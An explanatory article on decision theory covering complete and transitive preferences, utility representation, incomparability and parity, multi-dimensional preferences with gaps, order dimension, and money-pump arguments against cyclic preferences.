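# Completeness and transitivity of preference, and how combining several dimensions can produce cycles

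## What complete and transitive preferences are, and why a utility function needs both

In decision theory and economics, a preference ranks one option above another or level with it. Standard theories of rational choice let an agent like almost anything, but they restrict how its preferences fit together. Completeness requires the agent to rank every option against every other. Transitivity requires, for example, that an agent who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice also ranks tea above juice.

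In the nineteenth century, economists largely explained decisions by the amount of pleasure each option would bring. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure such amounts, and argued that social scientists should rely only on comparisons between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces this change to his work of 1909. Completeness and transitivity have been the core of economic theory's model of rationality since shortly after the Second World War, according to Mandler (2025) in the *Introduction* to *Economics without Preferences*.

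### The relations and the two requirements

A person with a free evening can go to a concert (A), see a film (B) or have dinner with friends (C). The basic relation is weak preference, written ≽. A ≽ B means the person ranks the concert at least as high as the film. For any two options X and Y, whether X ≽ Y and whether Y ≽ X together determine how, if at all, the person ranks X against Y.

| X ≽ Y? | Y ≽ X? | How the pair stands | Symbol |
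|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference | X ∼ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

Indifference is easy to confuse with a gap in preferences, since in both cases the person has no favourite. Someone indifferent between the concert and the film ranks them equally, while someone with a gap doesn't rank them against each other at all. Many philosophers think such gaps are common and reasonable.

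Completeness requires that, for every pair of options X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. This excludes the last row of the table. X and Y may be the same option, so completeness also implies X ≽ X. A person who ranks both the concert and the film above dinner, but has no ranking of the concert against the film, has incomplete preferences.

Transitivity is the requirement that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The most striking way to break it is a cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, has a homely example. You cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, and where you taste no difference you prefer less sugar. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you have a sweet tooth. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.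 (People with cycles may also pay for a round of swaps that leaves them where they began, the idea behind money-pump arguments.)

Preferences can fail to be transitive without forming a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. A drinker who likes unsweetened coffee cannot taste a single grain, and so is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, which has 999 grains, but the drinker prefers the first. This drinker only ever strictly prefers a cup with less sugar to one with more, so the strict preferences cannot form a cycle.

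The difference matters because acyclicity, the absence of cycles, is a weaker condition than transitivity. If weak preference is transitive, then indifference and strict preference are transitive too, even if preferences are incomplete. Suppose X ∼ Y and Y ∼ Z. Then X ≽ Y ≽ Z gives X ≽ Z, and Z ≽ Y ≽ X gives Z ≽ X, so X ∼ Z. Now suppose X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z. Transitivity again gives X ≽ Z. If Z ≽ X also held, then with X ≽ Y it would give Z ≽ Y, which contradicts Y ≻ Z. So X ≻ Z. Transitive strict preference can't form a cycle, because A ≻ B ≻ C gives A ≻ C, which excludes C ≻ A. In a longer chain, the same step removes one link at a time.

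The reverse does not hold, as the coffee cups show. Another counterexample is a person with A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ∼ C. Here even strict preference is intransitive, but it contains no cycle.

All of this assumes that we know when two descriptions refer to the same option. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman says he has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" until he knows the hour, the weather and what he is eating. The description of an option therefore has to include everything that matters to the agent. But if we distinguish options too finely, transitivity rules nothing out, because anyone with a cycle could insist that "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" are different options. The philosopher John Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to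 the other. As Hausman observes, this requires a substantive theory of what it is rational to care about, so transitivity is not quite a purely formal condition.

### The utility theorem for finite sets

A utility function u assigns a number to each option. It represents an agent's preferences if u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

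One half of the proof shows that preferences represented by a utility function u must be complete and transitive. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so u ranks every pair of options. "At least as great as" is also transitive for real numbers, so the preferences are transitive too. A cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, for example, would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

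For the other half one has to produce a function, and the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* do it by counting: let u(X) be the number of options, X itself included, that the agent weakly disprefers to X, that is, the number of options Y with X ≽ Y. Suppose the agent has five plans for the evening and ranks them

concert ≻ film ∼ dinner ≻ walk ≻ television.

The concert is at least as good as all five options, so it gets 5. The film is at least as good as itself, dinner, the walk and television, so it gets 4, and dinner gets 4 for the same reason. The walk gets 2 and television gets 1. No option gets 3 because the film and dinner are tied, but this gap is harmless.

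Counting always works. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity X is weakly preferred to everything Y is weakly preferred to, so u(X) ≥ u(Y). If X ≽ Y fails, then Y ≽ X by completeness, and by the same argument Y's count includes every option in X's. It also includes Y itself, which X's count leaves out, so u(Y) > u(X). Therefore u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y.

Applying the same count to incomplete or intransitive preferences shows what each requirement contributes. In the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, every option beats one other and gets 2, so the numbers represent three-way indifference where the agent has three strict preferences. If the agent ranks A and B above C but has a gap between A and B, the counts are 2, 2 and 1, which represent the gap as a tie. If A ∼ B, B ∼ C and A ≻ C, as in a short version of the coffee row, the counts are 3, 3 and 2, so B ranks strictly above C even though the agent is indifferent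 between them. The gap does the least damage, because the function still gives the higher number to the better option wherever the agent has a strict preference, and only equal numbers are ambiguous.

Hausman illustrates the same result with someone listing her options on lined paper, putting better options on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Completeness means that every option has a row, transitivity means that no option has to go on two rows, and a utility function is any way of numbering the rows that gives higher rows higher numbers. Utility in this sense is a position in a ranking, not something like pleasure that the agent tries to accumulate.

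Only the order of the numbers therefore matters. The evening's 5, 4, 4, 2, 1 could just as well be 100, 7, 7, 3, −20. Averages of such numbers are meaningless too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* demonstrates. If one gamble gives an even chance of options with utilities 2 and 4, and a second gives an even chance of options with utilities 0 and 5, their averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the top option's utility from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the options the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

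The theorem extends to infinite sets whose members can be put in a numbered list, but it fails for some larger sets. The standard counterexample is lexicographic preference, in which one dimension has absolute priority and a second only breaks ties. In Hausman's example, cars vary continuously in fuel efficiency and acceleration, and a buyer ranks them by efficiency, considering acceleration only when two cars are equally efficient. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent them. For each level of efficiency, the function would need an interval of numbers between the utility of a slow car and that of a fast one, and the intervals for different levels could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more levels of efficiency than fractions.

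The usual extra condition for such sets is continuity, which means that if a weak preference holds at every step along two converging sequences of options, it also holds between their limits. The car buyer violates continuity because she prefers a slow car to a fast one whenever the slow one is even slightly more efficient, but prefers the fast one when they are equally efficient. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, continuity is enough for a utility function on the sets economists normally use, though some discontinuous preferences have one too.

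### In what sense the two demands are minimal

Completeness and transitivity are commonly seen as the least one can ask of a rational agent, partly because they don't restrict the content of its preferences. In Hausman's example, a man can prefer a side dish of mouse droppings to carrots without violating the theory, unless he also prefers being healthy to being ill. The other reason is that an agent that chooses by its preferences needs every menu to contain an option it likes at least as much as any other, and a complete relation guarantees this exactly when it is acyclic.

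An option is best in a menu if the agent weakly prefers it to every option there. If a finite menu has no best option, then by completeness, for each option the menu contains another that the agent strictly prefers. An agent who starts at any option and keeps moving to a strictly preferred one must eventually return to an option already visited, because the menu is finite. The moves between the two visits form a cycle. Conversely, the options in any cycle form a menu with no best option, since for each one the agent strictly prefers another. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, accordingly treat choosing the top elements under some relation as a minimal condition of rationality, and acyclicity as the condition needed for every finite menu to have such elements.

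So transitivity is more than an agent needs if it only wants a best option in every menu. Transitivity adds consistency between menus, which the economist Amartya Sen split into two properties. Under property α, if the agent would choose X from a large menu, it would also choose X from any smaller menu that still contains X. Under property β, if the agent would choose either X or Y from a small menu, then in any larger menu it would choose both or neither. Choosing best options always satisfies α, because an option at least as good as everything in the large menu is at least as good as everything in part of it. The agent needs transitivity to satisfy β. Suppose again that A ∼ B, B ∼ C and A ≻ C. The agent would choose either B or C from the menu {B, C}. If A is added, B is still among the best options but C is not, which violates β.

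Conversely, if an agent's choices from all the menus in a finite set satisfy α and β, we can recover a complete and transitive preference relation, or ordering, by putting X ≽ Y whenever X is an acceptable choice from the pair {X, Y}. The agent's choices from larger menus are then the best options in that ordering and, by the theorem above, the options with the highest utility. Columbia University's *Choice, Preferences and Utility* acknowledges that this relies on strong assumptions, namely that an observer sees the choice from every menu and sees all the options the agent finds acceptable, not just the one it takes. With ten options, there are 1,013 menus of two or more.

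Even α has apparent exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who takes an apple when the bowl also holds an orange, but takes nothing when the apple is the last piece of fruit. A defender of α will answer that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two fruits. That is a fair answer here, but redescribing options in this way needs to be limited by a rule like Broome's.

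When preferences have gaps, a menu may have no best option even without a cycle, because the agent may weakly prefer neither A to B nor B to A. A natural fallback is for the agent to choose any option to which it strictly prefers nothing else in the menu. Acyclicity ensures that every finite menu contains such an option, but β can fail. If A ∥ B, both are acceptable, but adding an option C with C ≻ A and C ∥ B rules out A and not B, which violates β. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that if rationality does not require completeness, it does not require full transitivity either. His substitute, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, forbids only closed chains of weak preferences that include at least one strict preference. Unlike transitivity, it allows X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z with a gap between X and Z. The two conditions are equivalent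 for complete preferences, because if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z but not X ≽ Z, then Z ≻ X, which closes a forbidden chain.

Completeness is a small demand only compared with the requirements that follow it, and "minimal" is an odd word for it when the set of options is large. With five options there are ten pairs. A person who knows that one option beats the other four can choose without comparing the remaining six pairs, but completeness requires those comparisons too. Mandler calls the comparisons that modern economic models expect of people "herculean", because the options in those models include detailed plans for a lifetime of consumption under every contingency.

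Most of decision theory goes on to use expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities, and added two axioms to completeness and transitivity. Under independence, an agent that weakly prefers X to Y also weakly prefers a gamble between X and some third option Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds. Continuity, in its version for lotteries, requires that if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the probability-weighted average of some utility function represents them. The utilities then measure the relative sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam is indifferent between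 Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, whatever numbers one gives to those two cities.

### Three readings of "preference"

Whether an agent has complete and transitive preferences, or ought to have them, depends on what a preference is, which the formal theory leaves open.

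On the first reading, a preference is a disposition to choose: X ≽ Y if the agent would take X when it could have Y. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to build the theory on choice in this way, without mentioning mental states. This reading almost guarantees completeness, because an agent facing two options will end up doing something. But it also makes gaps in the agent's preferences hard to detect. An agent that sometimes takes A and sometimes B may be indifferent or may have no ranking, and the open textbook chapter *Transitivity and Completeness* argues that it is hard to design a test of behaviour that would tell the two apart. Transitivity, by contrast, is a hypothesis that the agent's choices can refute.

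The second reading, which is Hausman's, takes a preference to be part of a mental ranking that, together with beliefs, causes choices. It makes sense of preferences about things nobody gets to choose, such as whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. On this reading, completeness means that a person has mentally ranked every pair of options, which looks doubtful. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in Psychological Review, argues that completeness is neither psychologically plausible nor compelling as a norm. Many philosophers also reject it as a norm, because they think rationality constrains the attitudes a person holds but doesn't require an attitude on every question. A common compromise, due to Richard Jeffrey, allows gaps in a person's preferences as long as they could be filled without breaking transitivity or any other rule. It is also disputed who can have preferences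 in this sense. Some people hold that preferences must be states of mind, and so deny that machines and institutions have them, even if their behaviour looks like choice by preference. Functionalists identify a preference by its role in producing behaviour, so they don't have this reason to exclude machines and institutions.

On the third reading, to prefer X to Y is to judge that X is better. Unlike a mere liking, this judgement can be mistaken. Transitivity has its strongest support on this reading, since Broome holds that it is part of the meaning of "better", much as it is part of the meaning of "longer". (The philosopher Larry Temkin disagrees, because he thinks different considerations may matter in different comparisons.) Completeness has no comparable support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people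 living to sixty, and it is not obvious that a rational person must have a verdict.

The standard theory has trouble because completeness is easy to satisfy when preferences are read as choices, but transitivity is compelling when they are read as judgements of welfare. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that judgements of welfare can be incomplete and choices can be intransitive, and that neither need leave the agent worse off. Forcing the agent to decide does not solve the problem. Suppose someone has no ranking between a film and a concert, whether her concert seat is good or slightly worse, and she keeps whatever ticket she has unless an offer is clearly better. If she holds the film ticket, she turns down the good seat. If she holds the worse seat, she turns down the film. If her choices are her preferences, she ranks the worse seat at least as high as the film and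 the film at least as high as the good seat. Yet she would swap the worse seat for the good one, which violates transitivity.

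## Incomplete preferences: indifference, gaps and options that resist comparison

A person who is indifferent between an apple and an orange behaves much like a person with a preferential gap between them. Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an agent with complete preferences could replace every indifference with a gap without having to change its behavior. So completeness makes a practical difference only if gaps differ from indifference in some further way.

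Indifference and gaps are usually distinguished by how they respond to small changes. If a person is indifferent, she ranks the apple and the orange exactly level, so adding a few cents to the orange makes her prefer it. If she has a gap, some small improvements and some sourings (slight worsenings) leave her as undecided as before, though a large enough improvement may still decide the matter. Gustafsson defines a gap partly by this insensitivity, and treats a supposed gap that any souring would break as indifference. He also assumes that the insensitivity is symmetrical. If she stays undecided after some souring of the apple, she would also stay undecided after some souring of the orange, because the perplexity lies in comparing them.

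Small improvements also offer a way to tell indifference from a gap by watching what people choose. Someone indifferent between A and B should always take an improved A over B, while someone with a gap may take A over B one day and B over the improved A the next. The test is rough, because a change of taste or a mistake could produce the same choices.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer (A) and one as a clarinettist (B). Let A+ be the legal career with a modest rise in salary. The small-improvement argument, as the philosopher Ruth Chang named it, has three premises:

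1. The person prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.

By the first premise, either A ∼ B or A ∥ B. Suppose A ∼ B. Then A+ ≽ A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B by transitivity. Since she does not strictly prefer A+ to B, B ≽ A+ also holds. But then A ≽ B ≽ A+, so A ≽ A+, which contradicts the second premise. She therefore has a gap between A and B.

Raz stated the argument for values, using "better" instead of "prefers". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the version for preferences is older, since the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954 and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

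The argument depends mostly on the third premise. One reason to accept it is that if the person had considered A+ first, she would probably have said the same thing about it that she now says about A. But A and A+ cannot both be exactly equal to B.

Because the derivation uses transitivity, the premises show only that her preferences cannot be both complete and transitive. One could keep completeness and say that she is indifferent between B and each of the legal careers, even though she prefers one legal career to the other. Gustafsson considers a traveller with this pattern, who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, whether the Boston trip is free or costs a dollar. He replies that such indifference is as insensitive to sourings as a gap is, and exposes the traveller to a similar money pump. Calling the gap indifference would therefore not defend the standard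 theory, which also requires transitivity.

### Four explanations of hard comparisons

The simplest explanation is that the person does rank the careers but doesn't know how, in which case the first or the third premise is false without her noticing. Andersson and Herlitz, in the 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, reply that more study and expert advice would not settle whether music is a higher art than sculpture. But some facts may be impossible to find out, so this reply is not decisive. Ignorance of one's own preferences is, however, harder to make sense of than ignorance of values. If preferences are dispositions to choose, repeated choices should reveal the ranking. If they are judgements, a person who cannot reach a judgement has no ranking to be ignorant of. The explanation works best if preferences are part of a mental ranking that introspection can miss.

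Raz's own explanation is that the two careers are incomparable. Neither is better, and they are not equally good, because they cannot be ranked. This is plausible if there are several basic values with no common measure. He adds that a person can still choose reasonably, since there are good reasons for either career. But different values do not always prevent comparison. Mozart and a hopeless sculptor worked in different arts, but Mozart was clearly more creative.

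Chang builds on such cases to argue for a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equally good. Her argument starts with Michelangelo and imagines a sequence of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. She applies this principle at each step back up the sequence and concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative than the other and they are not equally creative, she argues that they must be on a par.

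Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. *Parity and Comparability* raises the worry that Chang's principle about small differences begs the question, because it leaves very little room for incomparability from the start. Both objections are serious, but parity could exist even if the argument fails.

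Two options can also be on a par without leaving a gap in anyone's preferences. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. A person who prefers law and a person who prefers music could then both be rational and have complete preferences.

John Broome's explanation is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. His chapter of the collection discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French in Britain. Suppose the option of staying is fixed but the danger of the journey varies. Leaving is definitely better if the journey is safe enough, and staying is definitely better if it is dangerous enough. The cases in between are borderline. Broome considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise, and counts a statement as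 definitely true if it is true on all of them. In a borderline case, leaving is better on some precise versions of "better" and not on others. Completeness may then be true even though there is no answer to which option is better, and the premises of the small-improvement argument are not definitely true.

Broome once relied on the principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now admits that the principle has exceptions. Elson gives a counterexample from his own taste in holidays. He prefers large countries to ones that are not large, and has no other preference about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is not better than Ireland. The principle implies that France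 is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large.

Broome gives another argument, which he considers suggestive but not conclusive. Within the middle range, the case for leaving seems to grow as the journey gets safer. Vagueness explains this, because leaving comes out better on more of the ways of making the comparison precise. If leaving were simply incomparable with staying throughout the range, it would stand in the same relation to staying however safe the journey was.

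Chang answers that stipulation can settle a vague question but not a hard comparison. If an actor is borderline bald, we can decide to call him bald and nothing remains to be found out, but if we decide to call banking a better career than interior design, which is better is still an open question. Some defenders of vagueness attribute this to anxiety about important choices. Chang replies that the question also stays open when a teacher compares two very different finger paintings by children, where little is at stake. Her reply weakens the analogy with baldness, although it relies on our sense that the question remains open.

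The dispute matters more for explaining preferences than for describing their structure. Suppose the person's preferences follow her judgements of value. If she judges the careers incomparable or on a par, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. If "better" is vague, the comparisons that hold on every way of making it precise also form an incomplete relation. A definite complete ranking exists only if the gap is due to ignorance, and in that case she doesn't know what the ranking is.

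### Whether rationality requires a ranking

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Like other axioms, it describes people inaccurately, but Aumann found it hard to accept even as a norm. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person may feel unable to give an honest answer, and others are too complex for her to have any insight into. She may also be willing to make only rough comparisons. In Aumann's example, she prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the odds are reversed. If her preferences were complete, continuity would require exact odds at which she is indifferent. Aumann doubted that rationality obliges her to name them.

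One objection is that she will have to drink something. A comment in the online discussion *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* argues that an artificial agent facing a choice will likewise do something, even if the preferences its behaviour implies are strange. But a forced choice reveals a ranking only if we read choices as rankings, and on that reading an agent with gaps in its preferences may violate transitivity rather than completeness, as with the film and concert tickets.

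Gustafsson defends completeness by taking a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. The agent then needs only a method that produces a ranking on demand, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. This is a good answer to the complaint that there are too many pairs, and to part of Aumann's complaint about complexity. It doesn't help with the two careers, where the person has made the comparison and her method has produced no ranking. The calculator analogy shows only that completeness is feasible for a limited mind. To argue that rationality requires completeness, Gustafsson relies on a separate argument that agents with gaps are open to exploitation.

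### How the unanimity rule produces gaps

Gaps arise easily when an agent compares options on several dimensions and has no settled way to trade one dimension off against another. Under the unanimity rule, X ≽ Y if and only if X is at least as good as Y on every dimension. The agent therefore strictly prefers X to Y if X is better on some dimension and worse on none. She is indifferent if the options are level on every dimension, and has a gap if each option is better than the other on at least one dimension.

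Suppose the person compares four careers by pay, in tens of thousands of dollars, and by how interesting the work is.

| Career | Pay | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| A+: law, with a rise | 9 | 4 |
| A: law | 8 | 4 |
| B: clarinet | 3 | 9 |
| C: clerical work | 2 | 3 |

The rule ranks four of the six pairs (A+ ≻ A, A+ ≻ C, A ≻ C and B ≻ C). The other two, A ∥ B and A+ ∥ B, are gaps because law pays better and music is more interesting. These gaps follow the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The person understands everything in the table, but the pay rise doesn't settle the choice between law and music because it doesn't make law more interesting.

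The unanimity rule is transitive. If X is at least as good as Y on every dimension, and Y is at least as good as Z on every dimension, then X is at least as good as Z on every dimension. So the rule never produces a cycle, however many dimensions there are.

Ranking one option above another only when it wins on every dimension leaves many pairs unranked. If scores on each dimension are independent and random, without ties, the chance that one of two options wins on all k dimensions is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. The rule therefore ranks half of all pairs with two dimensions, but only one pair in sixteen with five. It also doesn't let an advantage on one dimension, however large, make up for a disadvantage on another. A law career paying ten million dollars a year would still not rank above a career as a clarinettist, or below it, as long as music remained more interesting.

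An agent's preferences can also have a gap because two reasonable ways of combining the same comparisons disagree. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* describes a voter who compares candidates X and Y on three policy issues, using five standards such as experience and expertise. By each of three standards, X does better on two of the three issues. By each of the other two, Y does better on all three. If the voter first finds the winner by each standard and then counts the standards, X wins three to two. If she first finds the winner on each issue, Y wins all three issues. Nurmi concludes that she has no preference between the candidates. That follows if she accepts a preference only when both methods support it, but she could have a reason to favour one method.

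### Representing gaps with a set of utility functions

No single utility function can represent preferences with gaps, but a set of functions can. The agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high a number as Y. For the four careers, two functions are enough, one for pay and one for interest.

Other sets allow some compensation. Suppose the person adds up weighted scores but is unsure of the right weights, and is confident only that pay deserves between 40% and 60% of the total. At 40%, A scores 5.6, A+ scores 6.0 and B scores 6.6. At 60%, A scores 6.4, A+ scores 7.0 and B scores 5.4. Both gaps remain, because B beats A and A+ at 40% but loses to them at 60%. If the legal salary rises above $105,000, however, law beats the clarinet at every weight in the range and the gap closes, whereas no raise would close it under the strict unanimity rule.

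*Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) uses the same device to rank alternatives for a society, with weights on people's utilities. The larger the set of weightings that must give the same ranking, the more pairs remain unranked. Danan also considers a second stage for cases where the weightings give different rankings, which scores each alternative by the weighting least favourable to it. This would put career A above career B, by 5.6 to 5.4. The second stage settles every choice, but in general it violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

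Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the main result for lotteries. They drop completeness and assume only that preferences are transitive and that every lottery is at least as good as itself. If the set of prizes is finite (or, more generally, a compact metric space), such preferences satisfy independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

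p ≽ q exactly when Eᵤ(p) ≥ Eᵤ(q) for every u in U,

where Eᵤ(p) is the probability-weighted average of u over the prizes in p. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested in 1944 that a theory without completeness would need a utility with many dimensions, but they did not work it out.

With preferences of this kind, a person can strictly prefer a coin toss between two options to a third option, even though she prefers neither of the two to the third. For example, if the scores for pay and interest are the two utility functions, and a teaching job scores 5 for pay and 6 for interest, the person has a gap between teaching and A+, and another between teaching and B. But a coin toss between A+ and B averages 6 for pay and 6.5 for interest, so she strictly prefers it to teaching. This would be impossible with a single utility function, because the average of two utilities can exceed teaching's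 utility only if at least one of them does.

The set U is not quite unique. Adding the average of the pay and interest functions to it changes nothing, because whenever both functions favour an option, so does their average. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same functions by rescaling, adding functions together, adding constants and taking limits.

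Aumann's earlier theory used one function instead of a set. The function gives p a higher average than q whenever p ≻ q and the same average whenever p ∼ q, but the theory places no condition on gaps. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* by strengthening its assumptions. Under the axioms of Dubra and colleagues, a function of this kind always exists. For the careers, the sum of pay and interest works, and gives A+ 13, A 12, B 12 and C 5. An agent that maximises this sum never chooses a career when she prefers another on offer. But the sum is equal for A and B and higher for A+ than for B, although she has a gap in both cases, so nobody could recover her preferences from it.

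### Order dimension

Suppose an agent's weak preference is a partial order, meaning that it is transitive, ranks every option level with itself, and has no ties between different options. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller showed in 1941 that for every partial order there is a collection of complete rankings that agree on exactly the comparisons in it. The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of rankings needed to reproduce its comparisons and gaps in this way.

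A complete ranking has order dimension 1, and any gap raises the number to at least 2. For the four careers, two rankings are enough:

A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C and B ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ C.

The first ranking orders the options by pay. The second orders them by interest and breaks the tie between the legal careers in favour of the higher salary. The two rankings give the same results for the four comparisons the person makes, but differ on how A and A+ each compare with B.

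No partial order on five or fewer options needs more than two rankings, but some on six options need three. Suppose a renter can choose among six flats. Three have one amenity each, a garden, a garage or a balcony, and the other three have two each. She prefers one flat to another only if it has everything the other has and something more. She therefore has a gap between the flat with only a garden and the flat with a garage and a balcony. To reproduce this gap, at least one ranking must put the garden flat higher. That ranking must also respect her actual preferences, so it runs

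garden and balcony ≻ garden ≻ garage and balcony ≻ garage.

It therefore cannot also put the flat with only a garage above the flat with a garden and a balcony or, by the same reasoning, the flat with only a balcony above the flat with a garden and a garage. Each of these three reversals needs its own ranking, so at least three rankings are needed. Three are enough if each gives a different amenity absolute priority and uses the others to break ties.

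The order dimension is therefore the smallest number of dimensions that could have produced an agent's preferences by the unanimity rule, so the renter must be using at least three. The true number may be higher, since a person who considers five things may still end up with gaps that two rankings can reproduce.

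## The money-pump argument against cyclic and other intransitive preferences

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they can make an agent pay for nothing. An early example, due to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, appears in Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955). A department head offers Mr S. three contracts.

| Contract | Rank | Salary |
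|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

Mr S. prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is enough to outweigh rank. His preferences therefore form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, although the reasoning behind each of them is ordinary. (Thresholds like his, at which salary takes over from rank, are a common source of cycles.)

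*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a retelling in which the candidate already holds contract A. The dean offers to replace it with C for $20, and he pays. The dean then charges him $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. The candidate now holds A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

Davidson and colleagues used the story to make the slightly different point that Mr S. cannot choose rationally among the three contracts, because his preferences form a cycle and none of the contracts is best. This objection applies only when all three contracts are available together. The money pump extends the case against cycles to an agent who faces only two options at a time.

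### Why foresight defeats the simple version

Only one of the swaps needs to cost anything. Suppose Mr S. holds A, and the dean offers him C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, where A− is the full professorship less a $20 payment. If he refuses any offer, the dean makes no more. The payment is small enough that A ≻ A− ≻ B. If Mr S. considers each offer on its own, he accepts all three and ends up with A−, though he could have kept A.

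If he didn't know what was coming, the loss may show only that the dean knew more than he did, which can happen to anyone. A fair test therefore tells him all the offers in advance. He can then use backward induction, predicting his later choices first and using those predictions to make the earlier ones:

- At the third offer he would hold B, and would swap it for A−.
- At the second offer, accepting B would therefore lead to A−, and refusing would leave him with C. Since he prefers C to A, he presumably also prefers C to A−, so he would refuse.
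- At the first offer, accepting C would therefore leave him with C, and refusing would leave him with A. He accepts.

Mr S. ends up with C and pays nothing, even though his preferences are still cyclic.

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz overcame this defence by having the dean repeat any offer that Mr S. refuses, up to three offers in all. Refusing B at the second offer no longer lets Mr S. keep C, because the dean will offer B again and he will take it. He therefore ends up with A− if he accepts the second offer and B if he refuses it, and he prefers A−. If he refuses C at the start, he will use the two remaining offers to trade for C and then for B. Since he prefers A− to B, he accepts all three offers and pays.

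This version relies on the doubtful assumption that Mr S. trusts himself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. He needs that trust to predict what would follow a refusal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, consider the assumption implausible. If Mr S. expects one mistake to lead to others, he may have good reason to refuse the first offer.

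### The Upfront Money Pump

Their solution is to ask for the payment first. Mr S. again holds A, and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as Mr S. accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | the dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | B | the dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | C | he keeps A |

Mr S. could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but at the third offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave him with C, so he would accept B, which he prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave him with B, so he accepts A−, which he prefers to B. He has paid $20 to keep a contract he already had.

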